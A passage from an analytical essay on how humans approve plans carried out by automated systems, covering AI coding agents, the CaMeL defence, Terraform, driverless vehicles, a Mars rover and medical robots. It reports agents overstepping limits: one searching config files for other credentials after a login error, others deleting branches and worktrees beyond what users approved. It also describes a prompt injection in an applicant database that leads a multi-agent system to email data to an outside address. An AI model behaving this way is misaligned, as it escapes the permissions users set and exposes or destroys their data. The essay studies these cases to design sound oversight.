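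Enforcement therefore gives the reviewer control over what happens, but it reduces performance by an amount that varies a lot. It does not improve the plan. An AI judge's ratings of the ALFWorld plans barely correlated with task success (0.18 at most), and He and colleagues found that 235 of 717 tasks with a good plan still ended with the wrong result.

### When the world differs from the plan

Suppose a household robot's approved plan is to take a mug from the countertop, wash it and put it in the coffee machine, but the mug is in a cupboard. An executor that must follow the plan fails at the first step and, unless it has a rule for stopping, goes on to the sink without a mug. An executor that can replan looks in the cupboard, as everyone would want, even though that step wasn't in the approved plan. On ALFWorld, the executor that revised its plan after each step beat the one with a fixed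 plan by 4 to 11 percentage points with all three models.

Improvisation is less welcome in other settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. For the agent, this was much like looking in the cupboard, because a step had failed and it looked for another way to reach the goal.

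One response is to require approval again whenever the plan changes. The reviewer then sees every change, but if each step has a 10% chance of forcing one, a 20-step plan will need reapproval about twice on average. By then some of the work is done, so refusing the revision no longer leaves things as they were and might leave a database half converted.

A reviewer can also approve bounds instead of steps. The reviewer decides which folders and accounts the executor may use and how much money it may spend, and the executor works out the rest. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most of the user's approvals, is partly built this way. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, since the user can review those changes through version control. For riskier actions, the classifier applies more than twenty default rules, such as one against mass deletion of cloud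 storage, and also considers what the user asked for. Bounds work much better than a list of steps when something unexpected happens, but they permit every bad action that falls within them.

The executor can also stop. When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic has the agent look for a safer way, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and turn to the user. If no user is present, the process ends. Stopping works well when a half-finished job does no harm, which is true of most programming but not of driving in fast traffic.

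It probably makes sense to combine these responses, using bounds for work that people can undo and requiring a fresh approval for anything they cannot.

### Fixing the program before reading the data

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent that reads it mistakes them for orders. A plan that is only advice gives little protection, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

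CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the control flow before the agent reads any outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. A second, quarantined model handles the untrusted text. It has no access to sensitive tools, and its output goes into the program as a value that never reaches the first model. While the program runs, a separate layer tracks where each piece of data came from and, before each tool call, checks whether the security rules allow the call to use that data.

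Suppose a user asks a system to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, but the notes contain a hidden instruction to email the notes to a stranger. The instruction may distort the summary, but the program has one sending step with one recipient, and the instruction cannot add another. Text that the program reads can still affect which of its existing branches runs. For example, if a program pays invoices under $500 and asks the user about larger ones, it will pay a forged invoice for $499.

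CaMeL does not depend on a human reviewer, but it would make human approval of a program more meaningful, because the executor can follow only the paths in that program. It also eases the replanning dilemma, since the planner can include branches for events it can foresee and the reviewer can approve them with the rest. These branches give the reviewer more to read, and a program with ten independent yes-or-no branches has up to 1,024 paths.

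The guarantee can break when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data and the coordinating agent summarised it, both as planned. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The system sent an email the user never asked for, even though every agent followed its own plan.

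Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Attacks therefore rarely exploited the flaw in these tests even before the channels were separated, though an attacker who knew about it would target it. Separating the channels also made the agents somewhat less able to complete their tasks, though the most capable models were affected less.

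### Applying a saved plan

Software teams have used binding plans for years. Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, networks and databases, compares a written description of what should exist with its record of what does exist, then lists what it would create, change or destroy. The team can save this plan to a file and review it. *Create a Terraform plan*, a tutorial from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, says that Terraform will then perform only the changes in the file, even on another machine or later.

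According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for confirmation, because it treats passing the plan file as approval of that plan. Without a file, it computes a new plan and prompts for approval of that one, unless the user has turned the prompt off.

Terraform also detects when a plan is out of date. In *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a participant replying to kansberry explained that each new version of Terraform's record gets a higher serial number. The plan file contains the number of the version it was based on, and Terraform will not apply the plan if the latest number is different. If two colleagues prepare plans from the same record and one of them changes something, Terraform stops the other's plan, and somebody has to make a new one and have it reviewed.

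This binding has gaps too. The serial number belongs to the record, so it stays the same if somebody changes a server by hand. Some values in the plan, such as a new server's identifier, appear only as "known after apply", so the reviewer approves them unseen. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* also warns that in one way of using its hosted service, the plan people review is only a preview. The service computes another plan when it makes the changes, and if the infrastructure has changed in the meantime, it may do things nobody had a chance to approve.

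Terraform can work like this because it can determine nearly all of its actions before it starts. An agent looking for the cause of a bug can't plan every step in advance, since each step depends on what the last one found. It could still investigate freely with read-only access, then submit its proposed changes as a saved plan.

### One approved step, several actions

Even a strictly bound executor has room to choose if the approved step is vague. Suppose an agent's plan for tidying a software project includes the step "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the code, and programmers usually keep some branches on their own laptops and others on a shared server. The programmer approves the step, but the step could mean any of the following.

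| What the executor does | What it deletes | Can the team recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes old branches on the laptop whose work is already in the main version | 9 branches | Yes, the main version contains the work |
| Deletes all old branches on the laptop | Those 9, and 5 with unfinished work | Perhaps, if someone notices soon |
| Deletes all old branches on the shared server | 40 branches, most of them colleagues' | Only if somebody still has copies |

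In an incident that Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees* describes a similar case involving worktrees, the folders in which a programmer edits different branches side by side. The programmer had answered "yeah go ahead" to a proposal to clean them all up. The agent then deleted every one using an option the proposal had not mentioned, which overrides the usual protection for unsaved changes. It had needed this option for the first folder and kept using it for the rest.

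Automated reviewers also have trouble with vague approvals. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

The branch step would be much safer as a list like the disk cleaner's, with each branch's name, location and the identifier of its latest change. The executor could then skip any branch that had changed since the review. The programmer would have to read up to 40 lines instead of four words, but could see a colleague's unfinished work among them.

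## Vehicles: who approves a manoeuvre or a route

Approving a self-driving car leaves far more decisions open than asking an agent to "clean up old branches", which leaves it to choose among a few dozen deletions. An authority examines the type of vehicle once, before it goes on sale, and every car of that type then overtakes, turns and gives way without further approval. A person can also approve a single manoeuvre, judging one plan for a particular street and moment. For example, a car that can only get past a broken-down lorry by crossing a solid line might have to wait until a person allows it.

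Nobody could review every manoeuvre in this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's robotaxis drive over four million miles a week, and about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any given time. If the agents had to approve just one manoeuvre per mile, each would make about 340 decisions an hour, or one every eleven seconds. A car in a city makes many more choices than one per mile. Regulators therefore mostly approve the planner, and deal with single manoeuvres only in exceptional cases, if at all.

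### One approval for the whole type

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview of the drafts, the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, including the US, China and Canada, can choose to turn into national law.

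The regulation is not in force yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to take effect within about a month, but a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

The rules cover systems that do all the driving under defined conditions. Some of these systems drive only on motorways and then hand control back, while others need no driver at all. To get approval, a manufacturer first needs a *safety management system*, which covers who in the company makes safety decisions, what training they get and how warnings reach them. It must also submit a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to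 go on the market.

One claim in a safety case might be that the car gives way to pedestrians who step out from between parked cars at night. The argument would cover how the sensors detect them and where the car slows down in advance. The evidence might be 50,000 simulated encounters, a few hundred on a test track, and logs from public roads. The authority can then ask whether the simulated pedestrians include children, or whether the simulator correctly predicts what happens on the track.

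The system has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine that level. They may compare the system with data on real drivers or assess its behaviour directly, with no preference given to either approach. The authority therefore has to judge the manufacturer's method for determining the level as well as whether the system meets it.

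Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on tests with fixed pass marks than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Statistics support this approach. Suppose careful drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and a manufacturer's test cars drive 10 million miles without one. Cars with a fatal crash rate 30 times the drivers' would still have a 5% chance of that record. To rule out a rate worse than the drivers' with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

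A fleet on public roads covers that distance much sooner than a few test cars would. Manufacturers must therefore keep monitoring their systems after approval and report significant safety events, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. Monitoring can find flaws that the authority missed, although some of its evidence will come from crashes.

All this demands a lot of the reviewer. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. A mistake by that authority could therefore put the same flaw on the roads of many countries.

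No person approves a lane change at any step in this process. The regulation allows people to help a car from a distance but does not clearly define their role. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to remote functions 19 times and defines only one of them, remote termination. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes remote intervention as support with tactical decisions while the system keeps doing all the driving.

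### When the driver confirms and when the car goes first

In cars with driver assistance, the driver is still the reviewer. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that help steer, brake and accelerate while the driver stays responsible. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car might propose to overtake a slow caravan and wait for the driver to agree, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car pulls out by itself and the driver has to step in if that was a mistake. This is level 6 if the driver gets enough warning to veto the manoeuvre, and level 7 otherwise.

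The rules on system-initiated manoeuvres have changed several times. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists a first series of amendments as adopted. These introduced provisions for such manoeuvres and for letting the car skip its reminders to hold the wheel. But the forum also voted 41 to 0 to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres, because readers might misinterpret those references. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving these manoeuvres. The two decisions probably concern different versions of the regulation, since several exist side by side.

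In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft second series and sent it to the forum. According to the European Transport Safety Council's critical article *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the new rules let the car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that these systems were coming too close to automated driving.

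The Norwegian objection seems right to me in substance: the driver loses the gate but keeps the responsibility.

Drivers also have little time to intervene. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would let cars withhold hands-on reminders at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. At that speed, a driver who takes two seconds to notice a bad lane change travels 72 metres in that time. Confirming a manoeuvre also interrupts the driver, and someone who confirms every proposed manoeuvre out of habit isn't checking them.

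### Technical supervision in Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), combines approval of the vehicle with approval of single manoeuvres. Sections 1d to 1f, as last amended in May 2026, cover driverless vehicles that operate in a defined area. The vehicle needs an operating permit or type approval, and ordinary registration. An authority must also approve its operating area, so somebody considers the actual streets before the first journey. After that, nobody has to watch the vehicle continuously.

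Suppose a delivery van blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, next to a solid line that the shuttle is not allowed to cross. The shuttle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it has to enter a *minimal-risk state*, stopping in the safest place it can and turning on its hazard lights. It must then propose manoeuvres that would let it continue, such as crossing the line for 15 metres, and supply data for judging the situation.

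The proposal goes to the *technical supervisor*, a person who can release manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle. The supervisor must assess the proposal, and must release the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it does not endanger traffic safety. If the camera shows only the back of the van, the data are not good enough and the shuttle stays where it is. If the camera shows an oncoming cyclist, the supervisor can judge the situation but must not release the manoeuvre. After the supervisor releases a manoeuvre, the shuttle does the driving itself.

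In other cases, an impairment prevents the vehicle from handling the driving task alone. The law then allows the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle again carries out itself. The vehicle must first check whether the manoeuvre would endanger people and, if so, reject it and enter the minimal-risk state. This duty does not cover breaches of traffic rules, and it hardly could, because the procedure is meant partly for cases where the vehicle has to break one.

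On paper, this gate does well on the five conditions from the first section. The supervisor may release a manoeuvre only if the information is good enough, and can refuse. The vehicle stands still while the supervisor decides. The manufacturer must offer training, and the authorities can ask for proof of the supervisor's qualifications. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the vehicle stays where it is. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must enter the minimal-risk state on its own.

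How well the gate works in practice depends partly on how many vehicles one person supervises, which these sections don't limit. A supervisor with ten stopped shuttles has less time for each. Stopping can also cause harm, because a shuttle stopped behind a van may block an ambulance.

The act requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, but it doesn't list refused proposals as a separate item. Anyone calculating a supervisor's detection rate and false rejection rate would have to reconstruct the refusals from other data, such as the commands sent to the vehicle.

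### Remote assistance in American robotaxis

American companies have developed remote assistance without federal standards. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, is based on their answers.

The work ranges from trivial to fairly difficult. Waymo's agents may check whether a car is clean or empty, answer a question about the scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends a proposed plan to an agent, who can approve it or replace it, for instance with two lane changes around a blocked area. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest choices that would take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Motional and May Mobility therefore use something close to the German gate, whereas a Waymo agent who answers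 a factual question provides information before the car has made its plan.

All seven companies insist that the vehicle stays in charge. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the system in Aurora's self-driving trucks acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Tesla is the main exception to the rule that remote staff only advise, because its operators can drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

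| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
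| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive slowly as a last resort | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Markey's office is right that the differences in latency show each company setting its own safety threshold, but latency is probably not the biggest problem. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, and acknowledges that no study or federal standard gives a limit for remote assistance. A Waymo agent takes seconds to read and answer a request, so an extra tenth of a second from the Philippines changes little, especially if the car has stopped. But the scene can change a good deal during those seconds, and the car then has to detect that the answer is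 out of date.

The inquiry also found that only Waymo uses agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and leaves more complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the US. Markey's office considers a foreign licence no substitute for an American one. The difference matters less for requests that don't require knowledge of traffic law, such as checking whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat.

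Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. At 400,000 trips a week, that provides about 106 seconds of agent time per trip. That would be enough for a short request on every trip, but the figures are also consistent with most trips needing no help and agents spending much of their time waiting.

Only the companies know which is closer to the truth, because all seven refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo argued in its letter to Markey that the number of requests would reveal little about its system, since the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. It also called the data a trade secret. The first argument doesn't apply to another figure Markey requested, the proportion of sessions that changed the car's driving plan.

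Without the missing figure, it is hard to judge what the remote agents contribute. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Nobody approved most of the manoeuvres on those miles, so the record suggests that a good planner can be safer than a human driver without human approval of each manoeuvre. It doesn't show how the cars would have done without the agents. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. As the planner learns to handle routine cases, the agents are left with stranger ones.

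### A wrong answer about a school bus

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which a human's answer made things worse. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so.

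Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The case also provides little evidence about overseas staff, because the agent was in Michigan. The Austin school district had already reported several such incidents since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, a Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

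Markey's office argues that the January incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The assurance may well hold for dangers the car can detect. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. But a car asks for help when it is unsure, which is also when it is least able to recognise a wrong answer. If the car in the January incident had been certain that the bus's signals were active, it would have had no reason to ask.

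The wording of the prompt may have mattered too. The agent answered a question about a bus and its lights, but the "No" in effect cleared the car to drive on. An agent asked to approve the plan "pass this stopped bus" might have looked more carefully, though this is a guess, because the companies' letters don't include error rates for either kind of question. Waiting needlessly behind a bus takes a minute or two, while passing one wrongly could kill a child, so the car should need very strong evidence before it moves. One option is to require a second agent to agree. If each agent wrongly answered "No" in 2% of such cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so in 0.04%, but poor video would make them more likely to err together.

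### A route on Mars

The engineers who drive NASA's Perseverance rover have much more time. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so they cannot steer the rover directly. They plan a route as a series of waypoints, send it, and later see how the drive went. A mistake can be permanent, because nobody is there to free a stuck rover. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

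On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by an AI, Anthropic's model Claude. These were the first such drives on another world. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, describes its demonstration in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet*, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

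The team then ran the plan's commands through a simulation of the rover that modelled over 500,000 variables, to confirm that the commands worked with the flight software and to predict where the rover would be and what hazards it would meet. The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. One part of the route was a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than orbital images did, and the engineers split the route there more precisely than Claude had.

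Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. The second drive took two and a half hours. Between waypoints, the rover's navigation system steered around obstacles. It cannot plan far ahead, but during the drive it could see the ground directly in front of the wheels, and neither Claude nor the engineers could. So the engineers approved the waypoints and left the last few metres of steering to the rover.

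This gate had advantages that few others have. The engineers reviewing the plan were experts with time to think, and they could change or reject it. They also had information that Claude lacked, so they could find problems that Claude could not have found by checking its own work more carefully. However, two successful drives are too few to estimate a detection rate, and neither account shows whether the engineers would have caught a seriously flawed route.

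The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes, which would let them fit in more drives but also give them more routes to review. Giving Claude the ground images too would be easy and might well produce better routes, but the engineers would then lose the only source of information known to have led them to correct its plan.

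## Surgical robots and radiotherapy: approving a treatment plan

In medicine, a regulator clears the type of machine and a clinician then approves the plan for each patient, two approvals that road traffic mostly keeps apart. Hospitals also record errors and near misses, and some have planted errors in test plans to see who notices. Radiotherapy therefore has a measured detection rate for human plan review, which robotaxis and Mars rovers lack.

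### What the FDA clears and what it leaves to the surgeon

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a manufacturer may sell a surgical robot in the United States. Most robots take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device without such a predecessor can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA classifies it by risk. Later devices can then claim equivalence to it. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 44 took the 510(k) route, and only 19 came with clinical testing data.

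*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page FDA draft from September 2026 that covers the system's stability and delay, the control of instruments, software, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training, among other things. Most of these concern the machine and how well it follows the surgeon's directions.

The FDA leaves the choice of treatment to the surgeon and patient. It expects manufacturers to have training programmes but doesn't accredit surgeons' training. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that the agency has cleared robots for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate removal, on the basis of 30 days of follow-up. That is long enough to reveal most bleeding and infection but far too short to show whether a cancer comes back. In December 2025, the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP robot for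 a type of mastectomy, and a *Citizen Petition* (2026) asks the agency to withdraw clearance for that use until long-term cancer data exist.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the robots by how autonomous they are. At level 1, the surgeon controls the instruments continuously, and 42 of the 49 robots (86%) were at this level. Four (8%) were at level 2 and could perform preprogrammed actions for a particular task. Three (6%) were at level 3 and could also generate a plan for the individual patient. One mills bone, one guides prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. The review found no robots at level 4 or 5.

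The FDA's web page describes robotic surgery devices as "not actually a robot", because they cannot operate without direct human control. That description fits the da Vinci, whose arms follow the surgeon's hands, much better than it fits a machine that cuts bone while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues write that the safeguard for robots at levels 2 and 3 is that the surgeon reviews what the robot proposes and decides what it should carry out. They think this may be adequate for the robots now in use but not for more autonomous ones. They also warn of "predicate creep", where small differences between each new device and the last add up to a very different machine on the market.

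Surgeons still operate the three best-known new robots from a console. The FDA cleared two of them, Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, in late 2025 (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*). It granted De Novo authorisation to the third, Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*).

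Rules for robots that act on their own are still at an early stage. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) reports that the FDA's September draft excludes autonomous systems, although the agency thinks some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. The FDA held a workshop on such systems on 2 and 3 December 2026. According to the announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the agency wanted to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients how to weigh the benefits and risks.

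### A robot that mills bone

The TSolution One, made by Think Surgical, prepares bone for hip and knee implants. Its planning software uses a CT scan to design a procedure for the patient's anatomy. The surgeon can see how the implant would sit in the bone, change the plan and approve it. In the operating room, the team registers the anatomy by matching points on the bone to the same points on the scan, to locate the bone for the robot. The robot then follows a programmed sequence to mill the cavity for the implant. The surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool and can stop the robot if something looks wrong.

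This is a fairly straightforward example of the arrangement in the first section, in which software makes the plan, the surgeon reviews it and the robot carries it out. It works because bone is rigid, so the scan remains a good description of the bone being cut as long as the team holds the leg still.

The surgeon can refuse a plan or stop the cutter, but stopping is the weaker safeguard because doing so halfway leaves a partly milled bone, while refusing the plan leaves the patient as they were. The surgeon also approves the plan before registration. If the registration is off by three millimetres, the robot will carry out a good plan in the wrong place, and only someone watching the operation or a separate check of the registration can catch the error.

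Experts disagree on how autonomous this makes the robot. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3, whereas *Surgery 4.0*, using another scale, classifies bone milling by such robots as level 4. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, discussed in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, describes autonomy by who generates an option, who selects it, who executes it and who monitors the execution, rather than by a single number. In bone milling, the machine generates and executes the option, while the surgeon selects it and monitors the execution.

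### Soft tissue: STAR and SRT-H

Soft tissue moves and stretches, so a plan made from a scan taken before surgery may be wrong by the time stitching begins. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) therefore plans during the operation. The version that Saeidi and colleagues presented in 2022 joined two ends of bowel through keyhole surgery. According to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, a neural network found where the row of stitches should start and end. The system then proposed several suturing plans, the operator chose one, and the robot placed the stitches.

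STAR operated on four pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its needle placement, stitch spacing and stitch size were more consistent than those of expert surgeons in this controlled setting. But according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, it placed only 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals. The operator's choice of where the stitches should go didn't affect whether the needle would get there. When a stitch missed, safety depended on the robot or a person noticing and correcting it.

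SRT-H, which Kim, Chen and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* in 2025, has no complete plan for anyone to approve. It consists of two models trained on recordings of people performing the gallbladder procedure. The upper model takes camera images and produces a short instruction in ordinary language, such as to grip the gallbladder or move an arm slightly to the left. The lower model turns each instruction into movements. When a grip fails, the upper model can issue a correction, so the system recovers from many of its errors.

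The researchers tested SRT-H on the 17 tasks involved in clipping and cutting the duct and artery during gallbladder removal. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs were not in living animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight trials are also too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate, since a robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight.

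| System | Who proposes the plan | Who approves it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot's arms |
| TSolution One | Software | Surgeon | Robot |
| STAR | Software, with several options | Operator | Robot |
| SRT-H | Software, one instruction at a time | Nobody | Robot |

Because SRT-H's instructions are in plain language, a surgeon could in principle approve each one. That would be a safety gate, but with 17 tasks plus corrections, the surgeon would have to make a decision every few seconds. The surgeon also could not tell from the words "grip the duct" whether the robot had mistaken the artery for the duct, and would have to look at the image, much as in an ordinary operation.

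Neither system seems to have reached patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in humans, and *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) described much the same situation in September. However, the US health research agency ARPA-H is providing up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels, according to Medmarc.

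### A plan with thousands of settings

Radiotherapy has long relied on plans that no clinician could read step by step. The treatment aims beams at a tumour from several directions so that they overlap there and spare the surrounding tissue as far as possible. Staff or software first outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan. They add a margin around the target because the patient's position and organs shift slightly from day to day. The physician prescribes a dose in grays (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation.

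An optimiser then works out how to deliver it. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, it divides each beam into small "beamlets" and sets their intensities separately, as Fraass (2014) explains in a course for specialists. If *xⱼ* is the intensity of beamlet *j*, and *aᵢⱼ* is the dose that one unit of it gives to a small block of tissue *i*, the block receives

Dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ, with every xⱼ ≥ 0.

The optimiser looks for the intensities with the lowest total penalty. In a simplified case with a tumour that should get 60 Gy and a rectum that should stay below 40 Gy, the penalty could be

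w₁ × (average of (Dᵢ − 60)² over the tumour) + w₂ × (average of max(0, Dᵢ − 40)² over the rectum).

Raising w₂ protects the rectum better but makes the tumour dose less even. Someone has to choose the balance because there is no correct value to look up.

The software turns the intensities into movements of a *multileaf collimator*, a set of metal leaves that shape the beam. Each leaf has its own motor, according to Physics Today's *The physics of intensity modulated radiation therapy*. A plan that sets 120 leaves at 180 points on one turn around the patient contains 21,600 leaf positions. A physicist would need six hours to check them at one second each, and the check would not show whether the tumour gets its dose.

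So physicians and physicists look at the dose the plan is predicted to produce. Their main tool is the *dose-volume curve*, which gives, for each dose *d*, the share of an organ that receives at least that much:

V(d) = volume receiving at least d / total volume.

Limits on these curves reduce a large plan to a short list of tests. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) uses a prostate protocol that requires at least 98% of the prostate target to receive 57 Gy. The protocol allows no more than half of the rectum to receive 40 Gy, and no more than 3% to receive 60 Gy.

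However, a curve doesn't show where each dose falls. If the target measures 100 cubic centimetres, two of them can receive less than 57 Gy without breaking the rule, and the curve looks the same whether they are at the harmless outer edge or in the middle of the tumour. Physicians therefore also check the predicted dose slice by slice on the scan.

The physician mostly judges whether the balance suits the patient. The physicist checks technical details, such as whether the plan matches the prescription and uses the right scan. Other checks don't depend on anyone's judgment of the plan. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that clinics independently verify the beam's calibration and recalculate how long it should run. For intensity-modulated plans, staff can also run the beams on a detector with no patient present. The commission notes that such verification needs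 substantially more staff.

### How many errors plan review catches

Reviewers have a lot to check. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites an estimate that a patient's path from first consultation to treatment involves roughly 270 steps, about 100 of them in planning.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of potentially serious near misses at one institution. Of these, 356 began before the physicist's review, and the researchers judged that the review had caught or could have caught 180 of them (51%). Of those 180, 125 actually went through the review, and physicists caught 47 of those 125 (38%).

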